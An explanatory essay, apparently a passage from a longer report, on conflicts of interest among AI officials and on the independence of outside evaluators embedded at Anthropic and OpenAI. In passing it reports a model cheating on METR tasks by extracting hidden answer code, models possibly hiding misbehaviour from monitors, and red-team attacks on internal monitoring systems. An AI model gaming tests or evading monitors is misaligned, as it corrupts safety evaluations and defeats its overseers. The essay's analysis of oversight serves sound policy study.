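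The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and assessed them under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he would stay out of decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic and would not use information from ARIA to Anthropic's advantage. According to Stan (2026) in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*, these safeguards lasted five days from the public announcement.

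Clifford did not leave at once, however. McDonald agreed that he could stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, and set out further conditions for this period:

- He should stay out of discussions and decisions that could influence the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefit Anthropic, even indirectly.
- ARIA should not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained chair.
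- He should not use the post, or appear to use it, to support Anthropic's interests, fundraising or public profile.
- He should consider whether Anthropic's public positions could seem to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and raise any concerns early.
- ARIA should report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards.

The new conditions show that recusal alone can leave much of a chair's influence in place. A chair can leave the room for a vote on Anthropic, but he may already have influenced which projects the agency considers, and the colleagues who vote without him will still work with him afterwards. The ban on partnerships dealt with this by taking the decision away from everyone, but it also meant that ARIA had to give up a possible partner because of its chair's other job.

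McDonald called the safeguards comprehensive, but asked officials to look for ways to strengthen the department's handling of conflicts. He did not directly answer Onwurah's question about when recusal is not enough. A reasonable answer is that a person should give up one of the posts if the conflict affects a large part of the work. By that standard, Clifford's position at ARIA was hard to defend, because so much of its research involves AI.

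The public also knew less about Clifford's interests than the government did. In 2024, someone made a freedom of information request for the declarations of Clifford and another official, describing both as shareholders in the AI company Faculty. The government had previously said both men had declared all relevant conflicts to the department's most senior civil servant, but it released only part of the information requested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024). A private declaration helps officials manage a conflict but doesn't let outsiders check whether they did.

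Recusal is even less practical for the people who make release decisions at AI companies. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer nor a chief executive can step aside whenever a decision could affect the share price, because making such decisions is their job. Recusal suits someone whose outside interest comes up only occasionally, such as a board member with a stake in one supplier.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

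The UK government was stricter with Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. He became chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce in June 2023 and remained chair when it became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. He had invested in several of the companies whose technology the taskforce would study. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the agreement he made with the department's most senior civil servant.

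Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera. He also sold his stake in Faculty, although the department considered the company outside the taskforce's scope. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to gain nothing personally from them.

The agreement also fixed the sale price at the shares' value on the date he became chair. Selling shares in private companies can take months, and without this term he would have profited from any rise in their value while he was in office. If an official's stake is worth £1 million when she starts and £1.5 million when she finds a buyer six months later, she receives £1 million under Hogarth's terms, so her decisions in office cannot increase what she gets for the stake.

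Hogarth probably gave up a lot of money by selling his Anthropic shares, because anyone who sold at a 2023 price missed the steep rise before the listing. The size of his stake isn't public, but if he had kept the shares, the same rise could have made his conflict of interest much larger.

After divesting, he remained a general partner at the investment firm Plural and could continue his normal business there. He therefore agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope, and not to share confidential information with outside interests. He also agreed to stay out of government purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. The agreement combined divestment for the most serious conflicts with recusal for smaller ones. The department published it so that anyone could check the terms.

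Selling shares leaves personal ties and loyalties in place, as it did with Dan Hendrycks and Gray Swan. But if a safety scientist at an AI company sold their shares, their wealth would no longer depend directly on a particular release decision. A company could achieve this for its most important safety officials by paying them entirely in cash, although it might have to pay a great deal to match what colleagues earn in shares.

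### Rules for public expert panels

Governments face the same choice of remedies when they ask scientists for advice on AI. The EU's AI Act sets up a scientific panel to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the panel can alert the authorities to dangerous ones. Its members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. For lesser interests, the Act relies on disclosure. Members must publish a declaration of their interests, and the European Commission's AI Office has to manage any conflicts that remain.

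The United Nations relies more on disclosure and balance. The General Assembly resolution that created its scientific panel on AI in 2025 requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. It also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. This limit prevents one company from dominating the 40-member panel but does not bar company scientists.

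The difference partly reflects what the panels do. The UN panel summarises research, and other scientists can challenge its summaries in public. A warning from the EU's panel can lead to action against a particular company, so a member with shares in that company or a rival could do more harm.

The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises research for governments. AI companies have commented on drafts, but the independent experts who write it have the final say over its content. This prevents the companies from directly controlling the text, but individual writers may still have interests that readers need to know about.

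### Do strict rules exclude the experts?

Critics of strict conflict rules argue that nearly all the people who understand frontier models best have ties to the companies that build them. If governments exclude anyone with such a tie, their advisers may be independent but poorly informed.

The number of people a rule excludes depends on which ties it counts. A rule against any financial tie to a large technology company, even a past internship, would exclude 88 per cent of the AI professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla could establish. A rule against only direct company funding would exclude 58 per cent. A rule against only current ties would probably exclude fewer, since many of the ties the survey counted were old.

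However, the critics worry more about company staff than about professors. Company staff have much of the knowledge about unreleased models, and a ban on current employees would exclude nearly all of them. Former employees also know a lot, but many still own shares.

Divestment allows people with financial stakes in AI companies to enter public service. Hogarth's agreement let an experienced investor join on the condition that he divest. Anthropic's listing should make divestment easier for its former staff, who can sell their shares on the open market once the lock-up ends. The financial loss may still deter some people, particularly current employees who would lose unvested shares by leaving. A government that relied on divestment would tend to attract people who had already sold their shares or who cared more about the work than the money.

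Strict rules can also preserve expertise. After selling his shares, Hogarth could take part in most of the institute's work. Christiano kept both of his posts and had to withdraw from all of CAISI's model evaluations. If he had chosen one post, that institution could have used everything he knew. For an expert whose conflict affects most of the job, recusal may waste more knowledge than divestment.

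Governments can also hear from company scientists without giving them a vote. A panel could question them about a model, ask for the data behind their answers and publish their financial interests. Panel members without such interests would then write the conclusions. These members would need enough technical knowledge to notice an evasive answer, so a government would still have to recruit some people who had recently worked on frontier models and persuade them to sell their shares.

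## Outside assessors working inside the companies

A government panel that questions company scientists still depends on them for its evidence. Embedded assessors are outside evaluators who work inside a company with access to its models, records or staff, so they can see more of the evidence themselves. If the company's scientists profit when a model goes on sale, assessors who don't profit from the sale can examine the same evidence and publish a second opinion.

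### Testing from outside

Outside evaluators have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. They usually reach the model over an online connection, and OpenAI decides what else to show them. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June 2026, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited chain of thought, and written answers to questions about risk.

METR tried to measure the length, in hours of skilled human work, of software tasks that Sol could complete half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success, and METR trusted neither number. It still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models, partly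 because of test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

METR warned readers not to treat this evaluation as formal oversight. It had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Both sides understood informally that the review was only for secrets, and METR did not change any conclusions or soften any wording because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information.

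Such terms were normal. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included extracts from the company's contracts with assessors, who needed its written approval before publishing. The contracts treated the output of unreleased models as confidential, so if a test helped persuade OpenAI not to release a dangerous model, the assessors needed the company's permission to tell anyone why. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

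Outside testing is also limited by assessors' access to internal systems, which better publication terms would not change. METR noted that a model that misbehaves less may have become safer, or may have learned to hide its misbehaviour from the company's monitors. Telling these apart requires deep access. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees with such access spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses. METR reported a similar result at OpenAI in October, after a three-week exercise with a researcher from Redwood Research.

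### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*.

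OpenAI then published seven principles for outside assessments, which included giving the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it needs a deadline.

Evaluators set out their minimum conditions in a public letter: control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton. At the end of the month, the White House accord committed six companies to independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

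The companies offered less in private negotiations than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared an evaluator might carry secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods and conclusions. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

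### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to the METR employees as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks.

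METR is so far the only assessor at the highest of three levels.

| Level | Assessor | Scope and access | Publication | Anthropic's power over redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | A narrow task: the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August 2026 Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Can refuse publication |
| Second | None announced | More information than at the first level | No approval needed | Can redact; assessor can challenge this publicly |
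| Third | METR, six employees | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, with access close to a risk employee's; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed | Narrowly defined categories only; METR can challenge redactions publicly |

These terms address most of the objections to METR's June report on Sol. Anthropic cannot veto a finding just because it is embarrassing, and if it removes too much, METR can complain publicly without revealing the confidential information. The ban on architectural details is still a gap, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read.

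Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom bank regulators station permanently inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get rotating teams with decades of practice behind them, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so each METR assessor has to follow the work of nearly 900 people. Krell is right about the numbers, but a more serious flaw in the comparison is that bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

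### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the nonprofit's terms in full. Mowshowitz quotes at length from OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements.

| Assessor | Scope | Length | Access | Publication | OpenAI's power over redactions |
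|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, team of six | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports | Can request removal of confidential material, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Not specified | Sampled checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | After redaction | Can remove confidential material |
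| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; chains of thought; selected tests; safety case documents | Own report, with nothing on internal-only models | Can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public material |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internals to monitor and debug training | Not specified | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings as the work goes on; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Can remove confidential material |

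METR may examine only one OpenAI training run, but it sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring, still depends on the two agreeing on its scope.

Apollo may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can verify it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the gap. If the logs are missing too and OpenAI will not confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it can also keep Apollo from reporting real problems, especially when records are poor.

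Transluce has the clearest route for complaints. It can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), or go directly to the committee. The SSC will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This may prove the most useful term in any of the four agreements, because the SSC can halt a release and has had little independent help in checking what managers tell it.

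Transluce is allowed to examine internal-only models but not to publish the results, so the public will read only about the models that OpenAI considered fit to release. Axios reported in November that employees' worst fears concern the unreleased models.

### Do OpenAI's terms meet the pledge?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to staff. She said employees help assessors by telling them what they're missing. Her comments appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

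If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about her manager would be unlikely to accept that condition, especially after the October dismissals.

The three dismissed researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all regard the terms as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Balesni said that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. The three researchers have a dispute with the company, but Korbak had been its technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and knew what assessors need.

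Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves members of the research teams and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A spokesperson added that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment, that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The accord commits OpenAI to less than Altman pledged, and Mowshowitz notes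 that OpenAI did not mention his pledge.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Transluce, which accepted the terms and has no obvious reason to belittle them, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken the promise or is only late in keeping it. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who called the METR project extremely narrow, still considers the four collaborations a reasonable first step.

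Mowshowitz raises a different problem, which is that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. More time and more Slack channels would not fix this, because the assessors will study models, tests and monitors, but not the decisions people make with the results.

### The assessors' own conflicts of interest

An assessor without shares in a company may still depend on it, most obviously for money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment. Transluce, for example, is taking no money for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment.

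METR accepts no funding from AI companies and is funded by gifts from individuals, foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to lose a client. Individual donors might be the weak point. If one of them gave METR a large block of shares in an AI company, METR's budget would depend partly on a company it assesses, even if the company itself gave it no money.

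Assessors that refuse the companies' money still need access from them. METR could not do its work, or justify its funding, if the leading developers stopped letting it in. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

The Hugging Face investigation gives a rare view of this pressure. OpenAI first allowed METR and Redwood two days on site, but the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. They then changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. To their credit, they also admitted that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators after a serious incident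 had influenced their drafting and redactions. That fear made their report on the worst incident of the year gentler than it might have been, by an unknown amount.

Goodfire's position is the most awkward of the four. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that its founders value their independence, but OpenAI could make another offer, and a harsh report might make that less likely. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Contract work that makes models safer is fine, as long as nobody counts it as an independent check.

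Anthropic has a similar problem with Faculty, which it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, with details of access and reporting to follow. Faculty belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion over five years to a joint programme to expand independent AI assessment, as the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes in The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*. The purpose is good, but the partnership gives Faculty a great deal to lose by offending Anthropic.

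People also move between the assessors and the companies. Balesni helped found Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang came from the UK's AI Security Institute. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded, and Christiano now sits on the SSC, the committee that can hear Transluce's complaints. Such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small, and former assessors probably make better safety staff. But an assessor who hopes for a job at the company later, with shares, has a reason to be agreeable. OpenAI's protocols for the pilots provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. How much these help will depend on how long the periods last and which moves they cover.

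### What auditors of company accounts may not do

Accountants have had the same problem for much longer. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about as much from advising Enron as from checking its books. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires managers of US public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting and, at many of these companies, requires an independent auditor to check the assessment.

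The Act also tries to protect the auditor's judgement:

- A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hires, pays and supervises the auditor.
- The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audit.
- The partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.
- If a member of the audit team becomes the client's chief executive or finance chief, the firm must wait a year before it can audit that client.

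US securities rules separately bar auditors from owning shares in their clients and from most business partnerships with them.

By these standards, METR would do well on funding but badly on security of tenure. Goodfire could not both debug OpenAI's training runs and audit them. Faculty's link to the Accenture partnership would probably disqualify it. OpenAI's managers could not screen individual assessors, though someone would still have to check them for security risks.

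Zhang proposes extending the accounting model to AI, with regular independent audits of critical safety controls and regulators who investigate serious weaknesses. She argues that shareholders will want this information once AI companies go public. This would be difficult because AI assessors have few agreed standards to apply, whereas accountants check a company's books against detailed public ones. Audits could still begin with factual questions, such as whether monitoring covered every training run or whether the SSC received every test result. Conflicts of interest would remain under the accounting model, because the client still pays the auditor.

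California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, lost its audit provision before it passed. It only requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer can comply by reporting that none took part, and the law does not specify how independent evaluators must be.

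State audit rules could also be short-lived. Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden them, though the company has since promised to rewrite that part.

### Scope, publication and payment

Until a law requires audits, an assessor's independence rests mainly on its contract, and three terms matter more than the rest.

The assessor should decide what to examine, because a company that chooses the question can get an honest and favourable answer by asking about its strongest area. METR's freedom within a single training run at OpenAI is useful, but a problem may lie in another run. The company could keep a short written list of what is off limits, as Anthropic does, and leave everything else open.

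Assessors should be able to publish without the company's consent. The company could still have real secrets redacted, provided that the categories are narrow, the assessor can say publicly that it disagrees, and a deadline prevents the company from delaying the report until the model is obsolete. A separate rule should cover results on models used only inside the company. A summary of the risk, without technical details, would give the public far more information than publishing nothing, with little risk to the company's secrets.

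The company should also be unable to withdraw payment after a bad report. It could pay three years' fees in advance into a fund that someone else controls, or several developers could finance a pool that assigns the assessors. METR takes no fees, so the equivalent is access for a fixed term, whatever it publishes. Anthropic or OpenAI could still refuse to renew that access, but a critical report would already be public, and everyone could see that the refusal came soon after it.
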